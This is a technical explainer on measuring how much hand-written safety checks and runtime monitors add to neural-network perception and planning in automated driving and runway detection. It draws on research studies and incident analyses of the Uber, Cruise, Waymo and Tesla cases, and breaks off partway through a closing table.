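Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether engineers can safely reuse a properly measured coverage figure after retraining the network. In the CARLA driving simulator, a network that learned by trial and error drove a car. The monitor was ordinary code with no learned part. It compared two successive scans from a LiDAR sensor, which the driving network did not use, to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead. It braked if a collision was imminent.

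The researchers saved five checkpoints of the driving network during training and tested each in the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four sets of random events. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed each drive that ended in a crash exactly, but let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. If the monitor had been on for the whole drive, a false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

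The table compares the second and fifth checkpoints, which had the two safest driving networks. Crash rates are per kilometre. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map.

| Traffic | Network alone, 2nd | Network alone, 5th | Coverage, 2nd | Coverage, 5th | Whole car, 2nd | Whole car, 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.1200 | 0.1247 |
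| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.1296 | 0.1472 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.1725 | 0.2040 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.1924 | 0.2200 |

At every level of traffic, the extra training made the network safer by itself but made the car with its monitor less safe. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the network alone had 26% fewer crashes per kilometre after the extra training, while the car with its monitor had 18% more.

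Averaged over the four levels, the whole car's crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who combined the newer network's crash rate with the older coverage would have predicted a fall to 0.107, which underestimates the true rate by 39%.

The network's remaining errors were harder for the monitor to handle. With twice the vehicles, the monitor prevented about 0.52 of the 0.69 crashes per kilometre at the second checkpoint, but about 0.31 of 0.51 at the fifth. The crashes it couldn't prevent therefore rose slightly, from about 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre, even though the network was causing fewer crashes overall.

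How much a check adds depends on the mix of errors the network makes. For example, a hypothetical check might catch 95% of a network's errors with parked vehicles but only 20% of its errors with low debris.

| Network | Vehicle errors | Debris errors | Coverage | Errors that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| Retrained: better with vehicles | 20 | 20 | 58% | 17 |
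| Retrained: better with vehicles, worse with debris | 20 | 25 | 53% | 21 |

Both retrained networks make fewer than half as many errors as the original, and coverage drops sharply with both. The first makes the system safer and the second makes it less safe. A fall in coverage is therefore not enough to show that retraining did harm. The system becomes safer if

new failure rate × (1 − new coverage) < old failure rate × (1 − old coverage)

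In the test with twice the vehicles, coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60, below the roughly 0.66 needed to keep the car as safe as before.

Retraining doesn't always have this effect. Between the first and fifth checkpoints, the whole car became safer at every level of traffic. In the lightest traffic, for example, its crash rate fell from 0.228 to 0.125 per kilometre, even though coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57.

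There were already theoretical reasons to expect the problem. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, modelled how debugging can make each program more reliable while making the programs' failures more alike. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training a driving network on the monitor's alarms would make the problem worse. It plausibly could, because the network would learn to avoid the situations the monitor recognises.

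Even at the last checkpoint, the network alone crashed the simulated car about once every two to three kilometres, depending on the traffic. The results come from a single training run and have no margins of error, so the 4% increase in the lightest traffic could be due to chance.

The monitor also couldn't cause a crash, because the researchers ignored its earlier alarms. In real traffic, a sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision. The simulation ran at ten time steps a second, and the monitor gave false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of them. With the extra vehicles, the false alarm rate doubled between the first and fifth checkpoints, so the study may understate the harm.

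Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists but don't claim to know how common it is. No replication appears to have been published, and the paper had only six citations in Scopus in early 2026. Until someone repeats the experiment with well-trained networks, engineers can't assume that the effect is rare in real cars.

### A procedure for estimating the benefit

The first step is to list everything that could make the network and the check fail together. Engineers can then introduce each cause deliberately, using recordings or a simulator.

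| Shared cause | How it can defeat both parts | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt hides an obstacle from a network and a rule that use the same LiDAR | Delete or blur part of the sensor data |
| Light and weather | Fog weakens both the camera image and the LiDAR signal | Measure joint failures separately for each condition |
| Training data | Engineers set the rule's threshold on the recordings that trained the network, and both lack snow | Use recordings from a new place or season |
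| Calibration | A wrong focal length affects both the network's distance estimate and the geometric check | Change the calibration by known amounts |
| An earlier step | Misplaced eye landmarks spoil both the alignment and the rule that checks for closed eyes | Move the landmarks by known amounts |
| Requirements | Nobody considered a load hanging from the back of a lorry | Ask people outside the project to list hazards |

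For a second channel, the next step is to run both parts on the same recordings and count their joint failures. If each part misses 1% of 100,000 obstacles and the misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle about 10 times. If a tenth of each part's misses come from a common cause and the rest are independent, there will be about 108 joint misses. Sorting the joint misses by weather, time of day and type of obstacle helps identify the cause.

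Engineers estimate coverage from the current network's own errors. The measures that Guerin and colleagues proposed require this, because they compare the outputs of the network and the check with the correct answers. Artificial errors, such as those Bansal and colleagues created by deleting obstacles, can help engineers find weaknesses but can't replace the real errors.

The estimate will be rough if there are few errors to test. If a check catches 40 of 50 errors, the measured coverage is 80%, but the true value could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, which means the check could miss from 11% to 33% of errors. As the network improves, its errors become rarer, so testers need more recordings to find the same number.

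Engineers have to repeat all of this after every retraining. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing the network and the monitor separately. The operator of a passport gate can save some effort by running the new network on a fixed set of photographs and checking its errors again. Old recordings are less useful for a network that drives. The retrained network may steer or brake differently and get into situations the old one was never in, so engineers need to let it drive in a simulator, with and without the monitor.

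Engineers should also keep separate counts for each type of error, since the total can hide a new weakness. If more errors now pass the check, engineers can keep the old network, train the new one on the errors that the check misses, or extend the check to cover them. Training the new network further or extending the check requires a new estimate.

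## Testing the system with and without the check

The most direct way to measure what a check adds is an ablation, in which testers run the same inputs through the system with the check on and with it off. This uses the network's actual errors, so testers don't have to assume that the network and the check fail independently. The result can still mislead if testers leave out the cases where the system refuses to answer, or have nothing to compare those refusals with.

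### Setting up the comparison

If a check only accepts or refuses, one run is enough to compare the system with and without it. Testers record the network's answer and the check's decision separately for every image. For a gate, this means running the network even on the images that the gate refuses. Testers can then calculate safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost by counting the recorded results. A step that changes the image or the vehicle's path, such as alignment or emergency braking, needs two full runs, one with the step and one without.

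Testers should report the three measures together, next to the average safety gain from random refusal, which is *qe* for an error rate *e* and a refused share *q*. The number of errors that random refusal catches varies from one draw to the next, with a standard deviation of

√(R × e × (1 − e) × (1 − q))

where *R* is the number of refused images. A check that beats the random average by less than about two standard deviations may just have been lucky.

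*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) tested monitors for a network that detects objects in driving photographs. The monitors learned to predict the network's errors from conditions such as weather and brightness. Two of them did about as well as a monitor that guessed at random for each image.

A coin toss refuses about half the images, so it is a fair baseline only for a monitor that refuses about as many. When the researchers counted only dangerous misses of a stopped car ahead, a neural-network monitor had the highest safety gain and caught about 85% of the misses. But it refused 77% of all images, so random refusal at that rate would have caught about 77% of the misses. The test had only about a dozen such misses, too few to distinguish 85% from 77%. The researchers conclude that their own monitor can improve safety, but it caught none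 of the dangerous misses.

The sum of safety gain and residual hazard should be the same for every monitor tested on the same network and images, so readers can also use it to check published figures for consistency. In Salvi and colleagues' results for all missed objects, the sum ranges from 0.396 to 0.475. Some of the figures must therefore be wrong or come from different images.

### Three checks on a runway detector

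Dario and colleagues tested their position rule for landing aircraft together with two other checks. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed its box badly or reported a runway that wasn't there.

The second check measures four properties of the image: brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges. It rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The third check learns the ranges that values in the network's last layer take when the network is right, and rejects detections whose values fall outside those ranges.

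Dario and colleagues report the three measures in the table. The other columns are calculated from their rounded figures and don't appear in the paper.

| Checks switched on | Images refused | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error among accepted | Safety gain from random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Position rule | 20.5% | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% | 0.041 |
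| Image properties | 19.1% | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% | 0.039 |
| Internal monitor | 10.6% | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% | 0.021 |
| Position rule and internal monitor | 27.7% | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% | 0.056 |
| All three | 40.8% | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% | 0.082 |

The three checks together cut the residual hazard almost in half, but they did so by rejecting 40.8% of the images. Among the accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The checks rejected about 215 of the network's 447 errors, along with about 688 correct answers. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 182 errors.

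Most of the improvement over random refusal came from the internal monitor. It caught 88 errors, whereas random refusal would have caught 47 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The position rule caught 102, compared with an average of 92 for random refusal, with a standard deviation of 8, so its advantage could be due to chance. The image-property test's advantage could also be due to chance, since it caught 91 compared with 85. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these standard deviations, because images of the same runway resemble each other.

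The two input checks also added little to the internal monitor. Together they refused another 30.2% of the images, and the network was wrong on 18.9% of these, compared with 18.1% of all the images the internal monitor had accepted. The extra refusals were therefore hardly better than random ones.

The checks' combined safety gain is 76% of the sum of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues consider this close enough to the sum to call the checks complementary. But three independent random checks that refused the same shares of images would reach about 85%, so a combined gain close to the sum is weak evidence that the checks find different kinds of error.

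An even simpler rule, refusing an answer when the network finds no runway, might have worked as well. Every test image contained one runway, and the paper gives a precision of 0.869 (the share of detections that were correct) and a recall of 0.781 (the share of runways found). These figures imply about 0.9 detections per image, so the network found no runway in at least a tenth of the images. The rule would have caught all of those errors without refusing any correct answers, for a safety gain of about 0.10, the same as all three checks achieved together. This estimate is rough because a recall of 0.781 implies an error rate of at least 21.9%, not 20.2%. The paper may have used slightly different settings for the two figures.

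### Zero residual hazard on damaged images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They left out the position rule because the alterations didn't change the aircraft's recorded position. The table shows some of the results for the image-property test, with the refused share and the error among accepted images again calculated from the paper's figures.

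| Alteration and level | Network's error rate | Images refused | Residual hazard | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 1 | 24.2% | 40.0% | 0.153 | 25.5% |
| Fog, 2 | 26.1% | 78.6% | 0.062 | 29.0% |
| Defocus blur, 1 | 24.6% | 34.0% | 0.173 | 26.2% |
| Defocus blur, 2 | 42.1% | 100% | 0 | none accepted |
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0 | 0% of about four images |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 81.6% | 100% | 0 | none accepted |

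The residual hazard was zero in 6 of the 15 cases, but in all 6 the test rejected almost every image, so the system had almost none left to use. In 6 of the other 9 cases, the error rate among accepted images was slightly higher with the test than without it.

The test was at a disadvantage in these figures because each set contained only one kind of altered image. A real camera produces mostly normal images with a few bad ones, and the test is meant to separate them. If a tenth of the images had the strongest noise and the rest were normal, the test would have a safety gain of 0.119, compared with 0.072 from random refusal. If that tenth had moderate fog instead, the gain would be 0.057, compared with 0.052 from random refusal. The test therefore helps in conditions where the network usually fails, but adds little when the images only look different.

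The internal monitor had the opposite weakness. On the noisiest images the network was wrong 81.6% of the time, but the monitor refused only 13.2% of those images and caught fewer errors than refusing images at random would have. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the values behind each detected box, and there may be no box if noise hides the runway completely.

### How far the runway results apply

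Dario and colleagues designed the experiment to illustrate a way of classifying monitors, and they say the availability is too low for a safety-critical system. They used the small version of the network and three basic checks, none of which tested whether the runway's corners fit a possible position of the aircraft.

The network's box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70%, compared with the usual 50%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways fails the 70% test when it is off by about 18% of its width, and the 50% test when it is off by about 33%. The aircraft's position gives little information about such small errors, so a rule based on position was unlikely to catch them.

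About a fifth of the test images were also outside the position limits. The system was designed to refuse these images, so it is debatable whether the refusals should count as lost availability. The network's error rate on the images inside the limits was 19.6%. The other two checks refused about 26% of those images and had a safety gain of 0.064, still only slightly better than the 0.050 from refusing images at random.

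### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The image-property test flags images that differ from the training data, in the hope that these are the ones the network gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting wrong answers. Even a perfect detector would reject unfamiliar images that the network gets right, which reduces availability, and accept familiar images that the network gets wrong.

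One network classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly. It got 80.4% right at double the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. There is no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar. If an engineer puts the limit at double brightness, a perfect detector rejects all of those images, even though the network would have classified about four in five of them correctly.

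Retraining a network on the same data can change which images it gets wrong, but not which images are unfamiliar. A monitor's score for spotting unfamiliar images can therefore stay the same while the network's errors change. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors with two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. They found that excellent scores for spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety and didn't identify the monitor best at catching errors. They recommend judging monitors by the wrong answers they catch, which testers can count using any labelled dataset.

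In an earlier experiment, adding a monitor made a system perform worse on familiar images. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, added three learned monitors, one at a time, to a small network that classified traffic signs. They scored the whole system from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance. On familiar images, the network scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor, because the monitors refused many correct answers. The network was an old and simple design, so the drop may be a different size in current systems.

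Newer monitors examine more of what happens inside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) split the internal values of a runway network into 512 recurring patterns. They separated patterns related to the runway's shape from those related to its appearance, such as haze or colour. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns to check whether the network has found enough relevant features to be trusted.

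On an artificial dataset, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.96, meaning a 96% chance of rating a randomly chosen bad image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. If the ratings of good and bad images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that refuses 5% of the good images would catch about 80% of the bad ones. That would be far better than the checks in the table. But AUROC doesn't set a threshold, and an artificial dataset can't show how many of the network's ordinary errors the monitor would catch.

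### Rules that check a driving plan

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports a much clearer benefit from a rule layer. The researchers trained a network on 300 hours of human driving to plan a car's path. A hand-written layer then tested whether each plan was physically feasible, obeyed traffic rules and avoided predicted collisions. If a plan failed, the layer replaced it with the most similar acceptable path from a set of candidates. The researchers compared the planner with and without the layer in simulations based on recorded traffic in Palo Alto and San Francisco.

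| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With the rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the recorded human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of the collisions, but it added 63 cases per 1,000 miles in which the car drove too slowly, an increase of 29.5%. That increase is modest partly because the layer usually had another path available. Its rules also check directly for the error, by testing whether the planned path would hit something, while the position rule for the aircraft tests only whether the conditions are normal.

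However, the layer checks the car's plans, not its perception. As in the basic Simplex design, both parts relied on the same list of objects from the car's perception system, so the layer could not protect a cyclist missing from that list. The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how many perception errors a rule can catch. The result for close calls may also overstate the layer's benefit, because the layer checks the time to collision and the time gap to other vehicles, and the same two measures define a close call.

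Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rates, the network alone would have had about 14 collisions over that distance, and the network with the layer about 0.7. But the researchers didn't drive the same routes without the layer, so the road test can't show how many collisions the layer prevented.

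In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in 1,118 simulated scenarios. Their system chooses between the paths of two planners, one rule-based and one that combines a network with rules. A hand-written verifier rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds. If it rejects both paths, the car brakes hard. The car caused 40 collisions with the verifier off and 16 with it on.

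The overall driving score, which includes progress and comfort, also rose, from 92.8 to 94.2 out of 100. The verifier rejected at least one planner's path in 0.70% of time steps, but both in only 0.12%. So in about five out of six time steps with a rejection, the car could follow the other planner's path instead of braking, which is a strong argument for a fallback that can continue the task.

With its original, weaker check, each planner caused 25 collisions. The new verifier prevented about 9 collisions compared with that check, and about 24 compared with no check at all. The new system also brakes about twice as hard in an emergency, so the comparison with the original planners measures the combined effect of the better check and the harder braking.

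Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions and attributed 12 to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that began just before an unavoidable crash. If the same 12 were among the original 40, the verifier reduced genuine collisions from 28 to 4. The researchers attributed those four to noisy perception data and to the verifier's assumption that other road users keep a constant speed. Like SafetyNet, Mosaic checks plans rather than perception.

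In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), removing a geometric check for overlaps between the car and other objects raised collisions from 10 to 17 on 36 routes. The distance driven barely changed, so the check doesn't seem to have prevented collisions by keeping the car still. But the test was small, and the increase could be due to chance, since a difference of seven collisions is only about 1.3 standard deviations if the collisions are independent.

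The choice of scenarios can also hide harm. One test set in *PC-Diffuser* (2026) contains only the 68 scenarios in which the original planner crashed. A safety filter cannot raise the collision count on such a set, even if it causes new crashes elsewhere, so testers need the scenarios that the planner handled safely too. They should also report results by type of situation, because an average over all scenarios would hide differences between planners. *SAH-Drive* (2025) found that a rule-based planner alone did badly at overtaking and passing accident sites, while a learned planner alone had more difficulty with jaywalkers.

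*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) replaced the learned planner in a network called UniAD with a textbook method and kept the perception part. On one measure, the textbook planner's collision rate was 0.14%, compared with 0.53% for the learned planner. This suggests that the textbook planner was better at that task, but it does not show how much a rule would add as a check on the learned planner. Measuring that would require testing the learned planner with the check on and off.

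### What fleet crash records leave out

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers. These comparisons matter to passengers and regulators because they cover the complete system on real roads. But they can't show what the hand-written rules contribute, because there is no public data from a matching fleet that drives without them.

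Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 2. These invented figures fit very different explanations.

| Explanation | Crashes with the network alone | Prevented by rules | Caused by rules | Crashes with the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules make no difference | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The rules rescue a poor network | 12 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The rules do more harm than good | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

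Comparing the fleet before and after a software update doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because an update may change the network, the rules and the map together. The company may also have moved into new areas or started driving in worse weather.

Switching the rules off on public roads would be dangerous, and measuring the effect on crashes would take a long time. If the crash rate were 2 per million miles with the rules and 2.5 without them, each version would have to drive about 72 million miles before the expected difference in the number of crashes reached two standard deviations.

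An operator can learn more by recording every time a rule intervenes and replaying the situation in a simulator without the rule. Some replays will end in a crash that the rule prevented, and others will show that the car braked unnecessarily. The results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react, so the operator should run each replay with different reactions. Replays also can't reveal errors that the rules missed, so the operator has to look for those in crashes and near misses where no rule intervened.

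## Reading incident reports for how hybrids fail

The investigation of a single accident can show what a hand-written rule contributed, which crash totals can't. After a serious crash, investigators often obtain logs of what the software detected and how the car responded. Four questions help to separate the rule's effect from the network's:

1. What did the network report, and was it correct?
2. What did the rule do with that report?
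3. What did the fallback do?
4. Would the outcome have been different without the rule?

The fourth question needs the most care, because a rule that did harm in one accident may prevent others. The documents also have gaps, because manufacturers write their own recall notices and rarely explain in them which parts of a system are trained networks.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table shows how the software's interpretation of her changed.

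| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
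| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop, but the software never classified her as one. The software's classification of her kept changing, and a hand-written rule made this much more harmful. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Even when a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The sensor data showed her crossing the road, but the predictions didn't reflect this until she was in front of the car.

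Classifiers of this kind are normally trained networks, but discarding the history was a design decision, which Uber reversed after the crash. Fixing either the classifier or the handling of history might have prevented the collision. According to the NTSB, the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits.

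The software first recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and three more written rules then restricted the braking:

- The software waited one second before any emergency braking, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.
- Braking could not exceed 7 m/s², and it could not increase faster than 5 m/s³.
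- If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the software slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert. It did not brake fully just to reduce the force of the impact.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little, because the car could no longer stop in time and the software would only have begun its gradual slowdown earlier. If Uber had also allowed full braking to soften a crash, the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63. Braking would still have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full force because of a limit on how fast it could increase. Also removing that limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. These estimates ignore the time real brakes take to respond.

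The fallback was a human operator, who was looking down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. The software did not alert her when the one-second delay began, and its warning came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency brake, but Volvo and Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. They considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk and found that its brake would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of them, and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing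 its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real brake might have done worse. Even so, the simulations suggest that braking at almost the same moment Uber's software detected the emergency could have saved her life.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline, though the published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted.

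Before the impact, the software lost track of the pedestrian and then recognised her only intermittently. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, without having to identify it. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, but the braking came too late to slow the taxi much before impact. According to Exponent, the taxi could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

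The software next misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi's body blocked much of the LiDAR's view of the pedestrian. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* quotes Exponent's finding that only her raised leg was in view of the sensors used for collision detection. About a twentieth of a second after the taxi had stopped, the software began a programmed manoeuvre to leave the traffic lane and park in a safer place.

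A second wrong input helped to trigger the manoeuvre. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept the software from recognising this. The taxi did what its designers intended after a minor side collision in a middle lane, although it had not had such a collision and was not in a middle lane.

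Another check, for wheel slip, ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body held back the taxi while its left front wheel kept spinning, and the software responded to the mismatch by entering a degraded mode that slowed the taxi to a stop. Otherwise the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres. The check used a measurement that didn't depend on the mistaken classification, though it wasn't designed to detect a trapped person.

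Without the pull-over rule, the taxi would still have hit the pedestrian but would not have dragged her. Removing the rule would also carry risk, because a taxi that stays in a traffic lane after every light bump may cause another collision. Koopman argues that this taxi should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. Remote staff connected to its cameras within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. A rule that kept the taxi still for those few seconds would have given them a chance to prevent the dragging.

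Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, quotes the recall notice, in which the company acknowledged that its collision detection could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was.

### Waymo's utility pole and school buses

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, the company lists four conditions that had to occur together for such a collision:

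- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the taxi's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the taxi steer away.

The damage score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that the taxi doesn't brake for a plastic bag. The software had therefore detected the pole but underestimated the danger. If a network produced the score, the network misjudged the pole, and a rule that ignored low scores acted on that error. If engineers wrote the scoring formula, the formula made the software ignore a pole it had correctly detected. It isn't clear from the notice how the score was produced.

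Waymo corrected both the damage score and the map, according to The Robot Report. Either correction might have prevented the collision. A hard edge on the map would have kept the taxi away from the pole even with a low damage score. Removing the score would also have protected the pole, but the taxi might then brake for harmless objects.

The 2025 recall shows more clearly how a rule and a prediction can interact. Waymo's cars have features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way and drove past, a problem the features had not caused before the release.

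Prediction methods of this kind usually rely on trained networks, although Waymo doesn't describe this one. The features had not changed, but the new predictions triggered them when moving was wrong. Testing the features alone would not have revealed the problem. Terrosi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they retrained a driving network but left its monitor unchanged.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The remedy added another written priority, which ranks staying stopped for a school bus above clearing the way.

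A car can also detect a hazard correctly and respond too weakly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. Better perception would not fix this fault, because the software already had the information it needed.

### Brakes that fire without cause

Uber's one-second delay was a response to the real problem of false alarms, which can make a car brake for no reason. In October 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update could cause this. According to the recall notice, a communication fault between two chips made the neural networks run less consistently. The networks then reported wrong speeds for nearby vehicles, and the emergency brake reacted to collisions that were not about to happen. The braking rule worked correctly, but its inputs were wrong. Tesla switched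 off emergency braking in affected cars while it prepared a repair, which stopped the false alarms but also removed the protection.

An automatic brake can also activate unnecessarily when its distance measurement is correct. In 2019, NHTSA began investigating more than 550,000 Nissan Rogues after complaints of unexpected automatic braking. Nissan had linked some of the false alarms to railway crossings, bridges and low-hanging traffic lights. These solid objects reflect radar, but the car can pass over or under them. Measuring an object's height might help prevent such false alarms, but measuring its distance more accurately would not.

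Other complaints don't contain enough information to identify the fault. NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla cars in February 2022, after 354 owners reported sudden braking over nine months. A driver can report that the road was empty, but only the car's logs can show whether a network detected an obstacle that wasn't there or a rule triggered unnecessary braking for a real one.

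Crash counts have the same limitation. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking by the test car could cause such crashes, but so could inattentive drivers behind it, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

### Tesla's visibility check

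Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies only on cameras, and glare, fog and dust can blind them. Tesla therefore added a check to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this check fails to warn the driver when it should.

The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes. It had grown to nine, one of them fatal, when the regulator moved it to a more advanced stage on 18 March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the regulator had reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost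 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This pattern suggests a common-cause failure. Glare can hide the vehicle ahead from the cameras, and a check that depends on the same cameras may not detect the problem. Tesla began developing an update to the check in June 2024. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to the company's own analysis.

The visibility check may be partly learned. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the training data, error counts and classification thresholds of two versions of what Tesla calls its Vision Failsafe. These questions make sense only if Tesla trained at least part of the check. It would then be a hand-set threshold on a trained classifier's output, much like a passport gate's quality cut-off.

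The letter also covers what happens after the check detects a problem. NHTSA asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It separately asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real hazards. The answers could show whether Tesla made the check quieter to avoid false alarms.

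Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one about needless braking. NHTSA has not established that the check is defective, and the investigation was still open at the time of the memo.

Removing a check that never fires would not change the car's behaviour, but it might change the driver's. Someone who expects a warning when the cameras are blinded may watch the road less closely than someone who knows that no warning will come.

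### Four kinds of hybrid failure

The cases fall into four kinds, although some incidents contain more than one.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Could a network without the rule fail in this way? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule discards correct information | Uber's tracking history | Yes, if its design or training makes it ignore earlier frames |
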